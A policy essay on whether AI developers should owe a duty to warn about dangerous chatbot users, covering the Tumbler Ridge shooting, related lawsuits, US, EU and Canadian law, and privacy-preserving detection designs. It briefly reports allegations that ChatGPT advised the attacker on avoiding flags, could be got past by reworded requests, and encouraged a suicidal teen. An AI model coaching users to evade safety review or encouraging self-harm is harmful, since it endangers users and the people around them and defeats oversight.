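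Edwards controls for each state's suicide rate, which may cause problems because the laws could have changed that rate too, a possibility he examines in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013). His results could also depend on which states he counts as having a mandatory duty. He treats Virginia as having rejected the duty, while *The Tarasoff Rule* lists it among the states with a mandatory statute.

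One of the dissertation's checks also seems to contain a mistake. Edwards reasoned that a duty to warn shouldn't affect manslaughter, which isn't planned, and reported that it didn't. But 11 of the 12 estimates and all the margins of error in the main manslaughter table are identical to those in the homicide table, so somebody probably copied the wrong numbers. A second manslaughter table has different figures, but they are too imprecise to rule out a 5% rise. The published article also reports successful checks, so this mistake may not have affected its conclusions.

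Edwards recommends replacing mandatory duties with permission to disclose, or with no duty at all. The results for permission are too uncertain to support this recommendation confidently, since they are compatible with anything from a 10% fall in homicides to an 11% rise. The study also doesn't appear to have been independently replicated. It gives good reason to doubt that a mandatory duty saves lives, but it is far from proving that the duty causes deaths.

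### The case for a duty on AI developers

Lior argues that a similar duty should apply to AI companies. In Lior's view, a company that learns one of its users is dangerous has special knowledge and some responsibility for that user, and the law already imposes a duty on therapists who have both. The company could meet its duty by restricting the account, alerting the authorities or telling an emergency contact.

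Lior also thinks the duty might be easier to apply to a chatbot company than to a therapist, because the company hasn't promised the same confidentiality. That is true legally, but users may confide in a chatbot without knowing how little protection they have. If the main danger is that people stop talking about violent thoughts, that danger depends more on what they believe about privacy than on what the company promised.

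A stronger argument for a duty is that it would let courts in negligence cases ask what the staff knew and whether they responded sensibly, which is a fairly ordinary question. To show instead that a chatbot is a defective product, a victim may have to explain how a system that even its designers don't fully understand should have worked.

Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers may have less expertise. Because a chatbot has millions of users, the same error rate would affect far more people than it would in a therapist's practice. Often there is also no named victim to protect. Lior therefore proposes starting with a narrow duty that applies to conversations software has already flagged as dangerous.

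The lack of a clinical relationship may be the hardest problem in court. A therapist takes on a patient, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment, while most chatbot users have only opened an account. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police had received Moore's warning and had Poddar in custody, yet the court held in 1976 that they had no special relationship with him. By that reasoning, a developer doesn't owe a duty to warn just because its reviewers have read something alarming.

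### Would the duty have covered Tumbler Ridge?

OpenAI had flagged, reviewed and banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting, without telling the police. Lior calls the case relatively straightforward because people at the company had read the material. But it looks much less straightforward when we apply the four parts of the 1976 test. (A Canadian court wouldn't have to follow a California ruling, so this is only a comparison.)

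**Special relationship.** OpenAI could read the attacker's chats and close the account, but it wasn't treating the attacker and had no power to detain anyone. A lawyer for the victims could argue that a chatbot that talks to a troubled person for hours takes on some of a therapist's role. But no therapist took part in those conversations, and the reviewers saw them only after software flagged them.

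The abandoned part of the 1974 ruling may offer the victims a better argument. Under it, someone who made the danger worse can have a duty even without a special relationship. If ChatGPT did advise the attacker on how to avoid another flag, as Mother Jones reported, OpenAI's product may have increased the risk. The 1976 court found no facts to support this kind of argument against the police, but it didn't reject the principle.

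**Serious danger.** Some of OpenAI's staff reportedly thought the danger was serious enough to call the police, but the company decided it was not. Under Mosk's version of the rule, OpenAI might escape liability because it didn't actually predict an attack. Under the majority's version, a court would ask whether it should have predicted one. But chatbot review is not an established profession with standards that a court could apply.

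The case for a duty is weakest on whether there was a foreseeable victim. According to public accounts, the June 2025 chats described scenarios of gun violence, not a plan to attack a particular person or school. A court following *Thompson* would probably find that OpenAI had nobody to warn. The second account's final chats were about school shootings, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read them before the attack.

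*Jablonski* might help the victims here, because the court inferred from old records who the victim would be, even though the patient had threatened no specific person. But OpenAI had no medical file to request, and a duty to search for information about every worrying user would be far more intrusive than a duty to act on what reviewers have already read.

If a duty existed, OpenAI would have trouble showing that a ban was reasonable care. The court let the case against Poddar's therapists continue even though they had told the police and asked for his confinement, and OpenAI had done neither. The families would also have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the shooting, which is uncertain because the police already knew the attacker.

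The warehouse example would be a much easier case, because the man made a serious threat against a small group of people. A reviewer who knew where he had worked could identify them with a phone call. If the reviewer didn't know which warehouse it was, a court might have to decide whether the developer should have investigated further.

### The lawsuits so far

Many of the lawsuits against AI developers rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. The father suing Google over his son's death filed his case on 4 March 2026, alleging that Gemini was badly designed and that Google failed to warn about its dangers. He bases his negligence claims on the same alleged faults. In product law, "failure to warn" usually means failing to tell users that a product is dangerous, which is a different claim from saying that Google should have warned somebody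 about the user.

Lior thinks the 38 flags the father alleges could also support a duty to protect the son or the people around him. *Bellah* would be an obstacle to a duty to protect the son in California, because the court refused to make a therapist warn a suicidal patient's parents. The alleged plan to attack a truck might support a duty to protect the people around him, but Google would have had no obvious way to identify the driver.

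In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Both suits claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent. Adams's position is closer to Tarasoff's because a user killed her, but her estate's main complaint is about what the chatbot told her son.

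The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are the closest to *Tarasoff* because they allege that OpenAI should have told the police about a dangerous user. A court could decide the Raine or Adams case without addressing when a developer must report a user, but it would find that question hard to avoid in the Tumbler Ridge cases. When Lior wrote in April 2026, courts hadn't yet settled which liability rules apply when AI causes harm.

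### Reporting everybody or looking at nobody

A badly designed duty could push developers to report too many people. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, a warning always satisfies a therapist's duty, so a phone call can protect the therapist from a lawsuit even when further treatment would better protect the victim. A developer might likewise send the police a report mainly to protect itself.

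In the earlier example, the software flags 90 attackers and 100,000 harmless people, and reviewers refer 81 of the attackers and about 1,000 of the harmless people to the police. Suppose victims could sue over any attack by a flagged user, but nobody could sue over a mistaken report. The developer's safest choice would be to refer everyone flagged. That would add nine attackers and about 99,000 harmless people, or about 11,000 harmless people for each extra attacker, and the police would probably not have time to look into most of the referrals.

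The duty could also discourage developers from monitoring accounts at all. Much of the evidence against OpenAI exists because its software flagged the account, its staff discussed it, and the company kept a record. A developer without human reviewers would have had no staff discussion for lawyers to find. Lior recognises this danger, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence now that the risk of serious harm is well known.

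Mosk's rule would reduce over-reporting, because reviewers could dismiss doubtful cases without worrying that a court would second-guess them. But it would also give a company a reason to read less and to discourage staff from writing down their fears. Ignorance is a weaker defence under the majority's rule, but juries may decide that a danger was obvious because they know what happened next. Lawmakers can't avoid both problems just by choosing between "knew" and "should have known".

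The most defensible duty would apply when a human reviewer has read a serious threat against an identifiable person or group. The developer could meet it in any reasonable way, and the law would protect honest mistakes, whether the developer warned needlessly or failed to warn. This duty would have covered the two threats that Anthropic reported in 2026, against its chief executive and a Florida sheriff's office, and might have made Anthropic act faster on the first. But it probably wouldn't have covered the June 2025 chats in the Tumbler Ridge case. To include them, lawmakers would have to drop the requirement of an identifiable victim, and developers would then have to judge every user who writes about violence in general.

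Such a duty would also need a rule for developers that don't read conversations. Under some of the newer business contracts, only the customer sees the details of an alert. The customer might then be the only one that knows enough to owe a duty, although a bank or a law firm is even less qualified than OpenAI to judge whether an employee is dangerous. Courts would also have to decide whether a developer chose this design to protect its customers' privacy, to avoid being sued, or both.

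## What do current laws require, permit and forbid?

When a chatbot user threatens to kill somebody, US federal law and Canadian privacy law allow but don't require the developer to tell the police. European Union law may already require a report, depending on whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Canada's parliament is considering a bill that would make developers disclose how they decide whether to report such threats, but would leave that decision to them.

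### When a developer may call the police

The main American statute on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from revealing their contents. In an emergency, however, a company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A matching exception covers account records, such as a name or an IP address. Police who have no time to get a warrant can ask a company to use these exceptions.

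The Act may not cover chatbots at all. Congress wrote it for e-mail and for businesses that rented out computer storage and processing. A chatbot stores and processes what people type, so its developer is a little like one of those businesses. But the Act protects such data only if the company may not read it for purposes other than storage and processing, and chatbot terms usually let the developer do so. A developer could also argue that it is the recipient of the user's messages, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

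If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, a developer could hand over chats even when there is no emergency, and police wouldn't need the warrant that the Act requires for recent messages, although the Constitution might still require one. If the Act does cover chatbots, its emergency exception applies, but that exception is narrower than Anthropic's privacy policy, which also allows reports to prevent serious harm to property. To report a threat to property alone, Anthropic would have to rely on something else, such as the user's consent to its terms.

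Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten anyone's life, health or security. A company that uses it must then tell the user in writing without delay. Another provision lets a company go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe its information relates to a crime, including one that somebody is about to commit. That provision doesn't require the company to tell the user. Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* reported in June 2026 that the government had given notice of an update to the law.

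Neither Canadian provision clearly covers the Tumbler Ridge attacker's June 2025 chats. Scenarios of gun violence without a stated plan aren't plainly an emergency or a crime about to happen, so a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI not to report them. But OpenAI has attributed its decision not to report to its own referral threshold, not to privacy law.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

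Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. The service must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and has applied to hosting services of every size since February 2024.

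The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A saved chat history fits that definition fairly well, since people type the messages and come back to them later. A developer could object that users ask for replies, not storage, and that its own model writes half the text. Temporary chats fit the definition least well, because users have asked the company not to save them. In 2025 OpenAI published European user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature under the Act, but classifying ChatGPT as a search engine wouldn't settle whether Article 18 applies to it, because that article covers only hosting.

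If chatbots do count, OpenAI's threshold is probably too high for its European users, because a company can suspect a crime long before it sees an "imminent and credible" risk. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker's June 2025 chats had come from a user in France, OpenAI would have had to argue that the staff who reportedly wanted to call the police were worried about a person but didn't suspect a crime.

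The duty to report begins only when the company becomes aware of relevant information. The Act also bars governments from making companies monitor everything, and according to its preamble, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. A developer that never looks for misuse therefore has little to report. A court-made duty to warn would have the same weakness.

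American states have so far focused more on suicide. California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither law requires them to call the police. From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying any user.

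### When a company searches for the government

A U.S. law that required AI developers to look for dangerous users could make those users harder to prosecute. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but it doesn't normally apply to a company that checks its own systems for its own reasons. But if the company searches on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as a government agent. Its search must then meet constitutional standards, which often means getting a warrant, and a judge can exclude the evidence if the search falls short.

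A private company can become an agent of the government if the government encourages a search without requiring it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even though some of the federal rules only permitted the tests. The government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. The court still upheld the tests because of the need for railway safety.

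Courts might treat a law on chatbots differently. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The hospital wanted to push the women into treatment, but its immediate purpose was to collect evidence for the police, which the women hadn't agreed to. A law that made developers search chats for threats and send them to the police would resemble the hospital's policy more than the railways'.

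Congress avoided much of this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but states that they don't have to look for it. Appeals courts have mostly accepted that companies which scan anyway do so for their own reasons.

Even when a company searches voluntarily, police may need a warrant to look at more than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four e-mail attachments with known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that the officer had searched further than Google had, and overturned the conviction. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but the same problem could arise if an AI developer sent police a month of chats when its reviewer had read only one day of them.

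These rules mostly affect what happens in court. Police who learned of the warehouse threat on Thursday could still visit the man before the weekend, and in an emergency they can often act without a warrant. A compulsory search might therefore help stop an attack but make the attacker harder to convict.

### European limits on reading chats

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, including monitoring that developers choose to do. A developer that screens chats for abuse can claim a "legitimate interest", which it has to weigh against its users' rights. Under the regulation's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case can be such an interest.

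Article 9 forbids companies to use sensitive data, including information about a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions, unless a specific exception applies. A legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. People often tell chatbots about these subjects. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's highest court held that the ban covers a whole collection of data if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest when collecting it.

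A developer could ask users for explicit consent to use their sensitive data, but users would have to be free to refuse, and somebody planning an attack probably would refuse. The developer could also use the data to protect a life, but only when the person it relates to is legally or physically unable to consent. EU or national law can also authorise the use of sensitive data for a substantial public interest. A statute that allowed narrow screening for threats, with safeguards, would give developers a stronger legal justification than their own terms of service do.

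The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which is a legal reason to have a person review a flag before a referral. It also allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it, so Anthropic would have to justify keeping a European user's classifier scores for up to seven years.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced its Safe Social Media Act four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and impose duties on social media companies and chatbot operators. It isn't law yet. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported on 5 December that the bill's committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

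The bill applies to publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the cabinet designates them. The law professor Michael Geist, in *Everything All At Once*, objects that this would cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whatever their purpose. The bill probably wouldn't cover an assistant that only a company's employees can use, so it wouldn't help if the man in the example typed his threats into one at work.

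Under section 51, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody. It must direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open then and has human staff. The man's Thursday message should trigger this, but he could then close the window without the chatbot having told anybody about him.

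Geist calls section 51 "the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge", but it might not have applied to the June 2025 chats. It applies only if a user expresses an intention, and public accounts of those chats describe only scenarios. Mother Jones reported that the attacker could get past ChatGPT's refusals by rewording requests, and rewording might also have avoided an interruption.

The bill requires each operator to give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't require anyone to notify the police. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. This would improve on the single total OpenAI has published.

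The public will see less than the Commission does. Operators must remove the circumstances of police notifications from the published plan, along with anything that could harm an investigation. They may also leave out confidential commercial or technical information, and a company might try to use that exception to withhold its detailed criteria. The bill also does not specifically require operators to report how many cases reviewers dismissed or how long flags waited for review.

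The Commission must also publish guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and what information they should provide. It has to consult the police and the federal privacy commissioner first, and explain itself to the privacy commissioner if it rejects a recommendation. The bill's starting point for these guidelines is lower than OpenAI's threshold, because the danger doesn't have to be imminent:

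| Rule | What the company must believe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | An emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | It may disclose, if the Act covers chatbots |
| Canadian privacy law | An emergency threatens somebody's life, health or security | It may disclose, and must then tell the user |
| EU Digital Services Act | It suspects a crime that threatens life or safety | It must report, if chatbots are hosting services |
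| Bill C-34 | It has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person | It should report in the circumstances that the guidelines describe |
| OpenAI's threshold | The risk of harm to others is imminent and credible | It makes a referral |

The government must start a review of the law within three years of the review section taking effect, and then every five years. The review must assess how well voluntary notification works and recommend whether to make it compulsory. The cabinet decides when the law takes effect, so this could take a while. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who said the government estimated it would take 12 to 18 months or more for the new regulator to be appointed and begin issuing rules.

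### Disclosure or compulsion

Geist supports the bill's approach to police reports, though he opposes much of the rest. He argues that compulsory reporting would damage privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely, while disclosure lets the public judge the companies' policies first. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general says that after Tumbler Ridge her government asked for a requirement to report violent content, which the bill lacks. Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, told her that his government preferred guidelines.

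Some civil-liberties critics expect the bill to increase reporting anyway. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that a chatbot would have to scan every conversation to find all the dangerous ones. Under Section 12, operators don't have to search for "harmful content", but that term covers categories such as incitement and child abuse material, so operators may still have to detect a user's suicidal thoughts. Hannaford is right that software would have to examine every chat, but a chatbot already processes every message to answer it, and could show a crisis number without storing the message or sending it to a reviewer.

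Hannaford also predicts that vague duties and large penalties will push companies to keep, monitor and disclose more. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* similarly predicts that companies may send false positives to the police to be safe. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a company that breaches the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying an order or making false statements, the maximum fine rises to C$20 million or 5%. Osler doesn't list breaching the police guidelines as grounds for a penalty or a fine, so a company apparently wouldn't risk one just by deciding not to refer a case to the police.

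The pressure to report is more likely to come from bad publicity, the prospect of a compulsory duty, and lawsuits. A company that had published a very low number of referrals would look bad after an attack, and low numbers across the industry could lead the reviewers to recommend a compulsory duty. Courts have no professional standard for judging a chatbot reviewer, so a victim's lawyer could offer the Commission's guidelines as one. The voluntary guidelines could then influence companies almost as much as a duty enacted by Parliament.

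A legal duty to report would also invite a challenge under Canada's Charter of Rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. Hannaford cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that police needed a warrant for an internet customer's identity even if the company was willing to provide it. The police had requested the information in that case, so *Spencer* is a weaker precedent when a company contacts them first. It would be more relevant if the law specified what the company had to report.

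OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, asked the committee to build rights protections into safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). This amendment could address some of both sides' concerns. A plan that counted mistaken referrals as well as total referrals would give companies a reason to avoid both mistaken referrals and missed ones.

### Other people can demand what a developer keeps

A developer that stores chats to catch dangerous users can't guarantee that they will be used only for that purpose. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including from chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles, a dispute that almost none of the affected users had any part in.

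The order covered ChatGPT's personal plans and most API customers, but not business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, though the publishers could still seek access to those already saved. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Removing names helps protect users' privacy, but a long chat about somebody's job, illness and family may still identify them.

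Canadian police can already get a court order for subscriber information, and the government's "lawful access" bill would create a new kind of order. In The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government’s ‘lawful access’ bill* (2026), privacy commissioner Philippe Dufresne asks for limits on the information the new order would cover.

Bill C-34 has a useful rule for limiting such archives, but it covers only social media. When a company removes content that incites violence or promotes terrorism, it must keep the content for a year and then destroy whatever it wouldn't normally retain, unless a court order or a police preservation demand requires otherwise. A similar rule for chats that reviewers judge dangerous would give investigators time to request them and give users a date after which the developer would normally have nothing left to hand over.

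## Can users stay anonymous until there is strong cause to identify them?

Deleting chats on a fixed date limits what others can later demand from a developer. While it still has the chats, a developer can also limit what its own staff learn by letting them link chats to a user only under certain conditions. Unlike differential privacy, which hides every user permanently, this design hides a user only until a condition is met, such as a sixth flag or the agreement of three officials. Cryptography can enforce some of these conditions so strictly that the developer can't bypass them alone. But it works best with simple conditions such as a count, and a count is a poor predictor of whether a particular person is about to hurt somebody.

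### Splitting a key between several people

The basic tool is secret sharing. Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret number into n pieces so that any t of them are enough to recover it, while t − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of four people should be able to recover it. Sums wrap round at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 13 becomes 2. Somebody picks a random multiplier, here 3, and works out 7 + 3x for each person, where x is that person's number. Person 1 receives 10, person 2 receives 2, person 3 receives 5 and person 4 receives 8.

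If persons 2 and 3 compare their pieces, they see that the value rises by 3 from one person to the next. Going back two steps from person 2's value gives 2 − 6 = −4, which wraps round to 7, the secret. Person 3 alone has only the 5, which a multiplier of 9 would produce if the secret were 0, and a multiplier of 5 would produce if it were 1. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one multiplier, so person 3 learns nothing about the secret from the 5 alone.

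In general, a scheme that requires t people to recover a secret uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is the secret (LibreTexts, *Shamir Secret Sharing*). Real systems also replace 11 with a very large prime, and the secret is usually an encryption key.

A developer could encrypt its users' names and divide the key among itself, a privacy regulator and a court, so that any two of them could reveal a name. Users would have to trust that no two of them would collude. Encryption also can't ensure that the key holders examine the evidence, so the requirement for strong cause could weaken if busy staff at two of these bodies began approving every request.

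If one key protects every name, even a justified request is risky, because the holders who rebuild the key could keep a copy. The developer could avoid this by using a separate key for each user, or a method in which each holder does part of the unlocking and nobody assembles the whole key. The holders would also have to answer quickly. In the warehouse example, they would have from Thursday until the weekend.

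### Apple's plan to count matches

Apple's 2021 plan to detect child abuse images also used secret sharing, but the shares came from a user's own photographs, so no official had to agree before Apple could look.

In the design Apple (2021) published, an iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph before uploading it to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list made from known abuse images, without being able to tell whether it matched. It would then upload the photograph with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing a low-resolution copy. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that each match would give Apple's servers one share of a key. With about 30 shares, the servers could rebuild the key and open the vouchers of the matching photographs.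 All other vouchers would stay sealed. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches below that threshold.

Apple's reviewers would then look at the copies. If they confirmed abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

Apple had tested the fingerprints on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. That claim is reasonable if false matches are independent, because an account would then need more than five million photographs to reach that level of risk. But they may not be independent, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene may get 40 nearly identical fingerprints, and if one matches by mistake, the others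 may too. The user would then have depended mainly on the reviewers to catch the mistake.

The method would also have spared Mark, the San Francisco father whom Google reported over photographs for his son's doctor, because his pictures were not on a list. For the same reason, it would have missed newly made images of abuse.

Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers set out the main objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). Apple could lower the threshold, and governments could press it to search for other kinds of picture. Apple had promised to refuse such requests, to publish the threshold with each version of its software, and never to set it below what the one-in-a-trillion figure required. The researchers replied that Apple had given way to governments before, for example by moving its Chinese customers' data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company.

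Apple planned to use only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently. Abelson and colleagues asked what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. They also reported that, within 48 hours of the fingerprint software becoming public, anonymous programmers had made harmless pictures that produced false matches. Someone could send such pictures to a person to get them into trouble. Apple had planned to guard against this with a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers before human review.

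EFF, a digital rights group, called the plan "a fully built system just waiting for governmental pressure". But *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by two technical directors in British intelligence, describes the privacy risk of scanning on people's devices as "likely manageable in the majority of cases", depending on the service.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes a letter in which Apple's Erik Neuenschwander says the company had concluded it could not scan iCloud photos without endangering users' security and privacy. He cited new openings for attackers and the risk of sweeping in innocent people. Apple, which had designed the safeguards, was now largely making its critics' arguments. But Apple never ran the system, so we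 can't know whether its threshold would have survived political pressure.

Users would have had to trust Apple, the organisations that supplied the fingerprints, and the outside researchers who inspected the software. Apple could have lowered the threshold with a software update. Researchers would probably have noticed, but users could have avoided the change only by turning off iCloud Photos. Vouchers already on Apple's servers would have kept the old threshold unless the update made phones create new vouchers, because the shares in the existing ones came from the old polynomial.

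### Counting flags on a chatbot

Apple's method checks whether a file is on a list, but nobody can list every threat a person might type. A chatbot developer would instead need a classifier to flag chats, and could then reveal an account only after its chats had received a certain number of flags.

Suppose that each of a billion innocent users has 1,000 conversations a year, and that the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000. The average user then gets 0.1 false flags a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

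1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.000155,

or about 155,000 people. Each extra flag that the developer requires cuts the number sharply:

| Flags required in a year | Innocent users exposed, out of a billion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million |
| 2 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 155,000 |
| 4 | 3,800 |
| 5 | 77 |
| 6 | 1 |

This makes counting look much better than it is, because false flags tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. Abelson and colleagues expected that scanning messages for a list of suspicious words would keep flagging hunters, gun collectors and writers. Suppose that 100,000 of the billion users write crime novels or do something similar, and that the classifier wrongly flags one in 100 of their conversations. Its overall error rate rises by only about 1%, but these people get an average of ten false flags each a year, and about 93,000 of them reach six.

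A reviewer who read the chats would probably recognise a novel and not identify the writer, but somebody would still have read the private drafts of 93,000 people. Requiring 20 flags would reduce that number to about 350, but it would also keep a dangerous person anonymous until the 20th flag.

A person who makes one clear threat never reaches six flags. The man in the warehouse example probably gets one flag, on Thursday. The two people whom Anthropic reported to the police in 2026 each made their threats in only one or two messages, so a six-flag rule would have kept both anonymous. The rule might have exposed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who wrote a great deal, but the count would have restarted from zero on the second account.

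A developer could let one very explicit threat count as six flags. But the users in this example have a trillion conversations a year in total, so if the classifier wrongly gave six flags to one conversation in ten million, it would do so 100,000 times a year.

Users would have to trust whoever trains the classifier as well as whoever sets the number of flags required. A developer could keep its promise to require at least six flags before identifying a user, yet still be able to identify more users by making the classifier more sensitive. If false flags became ten times as common, the number of innocent users with six or more flags would rise from one to about 590,000.

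### Banning people without knowing who they are

Counting flags works only if the developer can tell which ones belong to the same person, but anyone can open another account with a new e-mail address. Anonymous credentials could make extra accounts harder to open without giving the developer a name. An issuer, such as a government office or a phone company, checks that a person hasn't already received a credential, then signs a secret number stored on that person's device. The device can later prove to a chatbot service that it holds a signed number without revealing the number.

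In 2007 Patrick Tsang, Man Ho Au, Apu Kapadia and Sean Smith published a way to ban such users. At each visit, the device leaves a ticket computed from its secret number and a fresh random value, so two tickets from one device look unrelated. If a visitor misbehaves, the service adds that visit's ticket to a public list. From then on, every device has to prove that none of the listed tickets came from its number. A banned person's device can't do this, so the service turns it away without learning who the person is. In the original design, the work for each visit grew with the length of the list, which would be a problem for a service with many thousands of bans.

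Because the service can't connect one visit with the next, its reviewers also couldn't read the warehouse man's first three messages alongside the fourth. A developer could avoid this by having each device use one lasting pseudonym for its service. The pseudonym would act as an account that a banned user couldn't easily replace, which might have kept the Tumbler Ridge attacker from returning.

Such a ban doesn't protect people outside the service. If a chat identifies the warehouse, the developer can warn its managers that somebody has threatened them, but it can't tell the police who made the threat. If the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office had used an anonymous credential, deputies might have had only the text of her threat. The issuer could store an encrypted name with each credential and split the decryption key among several bodies, but users would then again have to trust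 whoever holds the pieces.

Even without a stored name, users have to trust the issuer to give each person only one credential. They also have to trust the service not to identify them in other ways, such as from a payment or an IP address. The service could weaken the arrangement by banning people for less, or by later accepting only credentials that carry a name. People without an identity document or a phone might not get a credential.

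### Reading chats inside sealed hardware

A developer can also let software read the chats while keeping its staff out. Encryption has long protected data in storage and as it crosses the internet. But a prompt normally sits in readable form in a computer's memory while a model works on it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Trusted execution environments protect that memory too. The chip signs a statement of which software it is running, and the user's device can check it before sending anything.

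Several companies now run AI models this way. In April 2025, Meta announced a version for WhatsApp tasks such as summarising unread messages. This version also uses anonymous credentials, which let Meta check that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without learning which one. *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat* reports that in October 2026 Brave, a browser company, introduced encrypted chats with one of its assistant's models. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers sealed hardware to businesses.

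OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems for business customers rely more on where the records are stored and who holds the encryption keys. OpenAI began to roll out its system, Private Safety Processing, in September 2026. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, it encrypts flagged exchanges and a sample of others, then writes them to the customer's own storage for 30 days, during which the customer must not delete them. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but if the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't open them.

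These designs leave the companies' staff with very different amounts of information:

| System | Where the text is readable | What staff should be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Sealed hardware | Neither the messages nor which user sent them |
| Brave's Leo, with the GLM model | Sealed hardware | No chats |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Sealed hardware for a single customer | No customer data |
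| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | To automated systems, and to the customer | The category and severity of an alert, and the index |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | To automated systems, and to the customer | No chats, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Belfort's Bel-0 | Only on the user's device | Encrypted text |

Belfort goes furthest in protecting privacy, because its model computes on text that stays encrypted throughout. The service is a research preview running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the company asks visitors not to enter real sensitive data. A classifier could also run on the encrypted text, but its result would be encrypted under the user's key, so the user would decide whether anyone else learned of a flag.

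Sealed hardware avoids that difficulty. The developer could run a classifier inside it and release only an alert, or release the account's identity only after several alerts. To count alerts over time, the sealed software would need to store a record of each user, and anyone who could change the software could change how it used that record.

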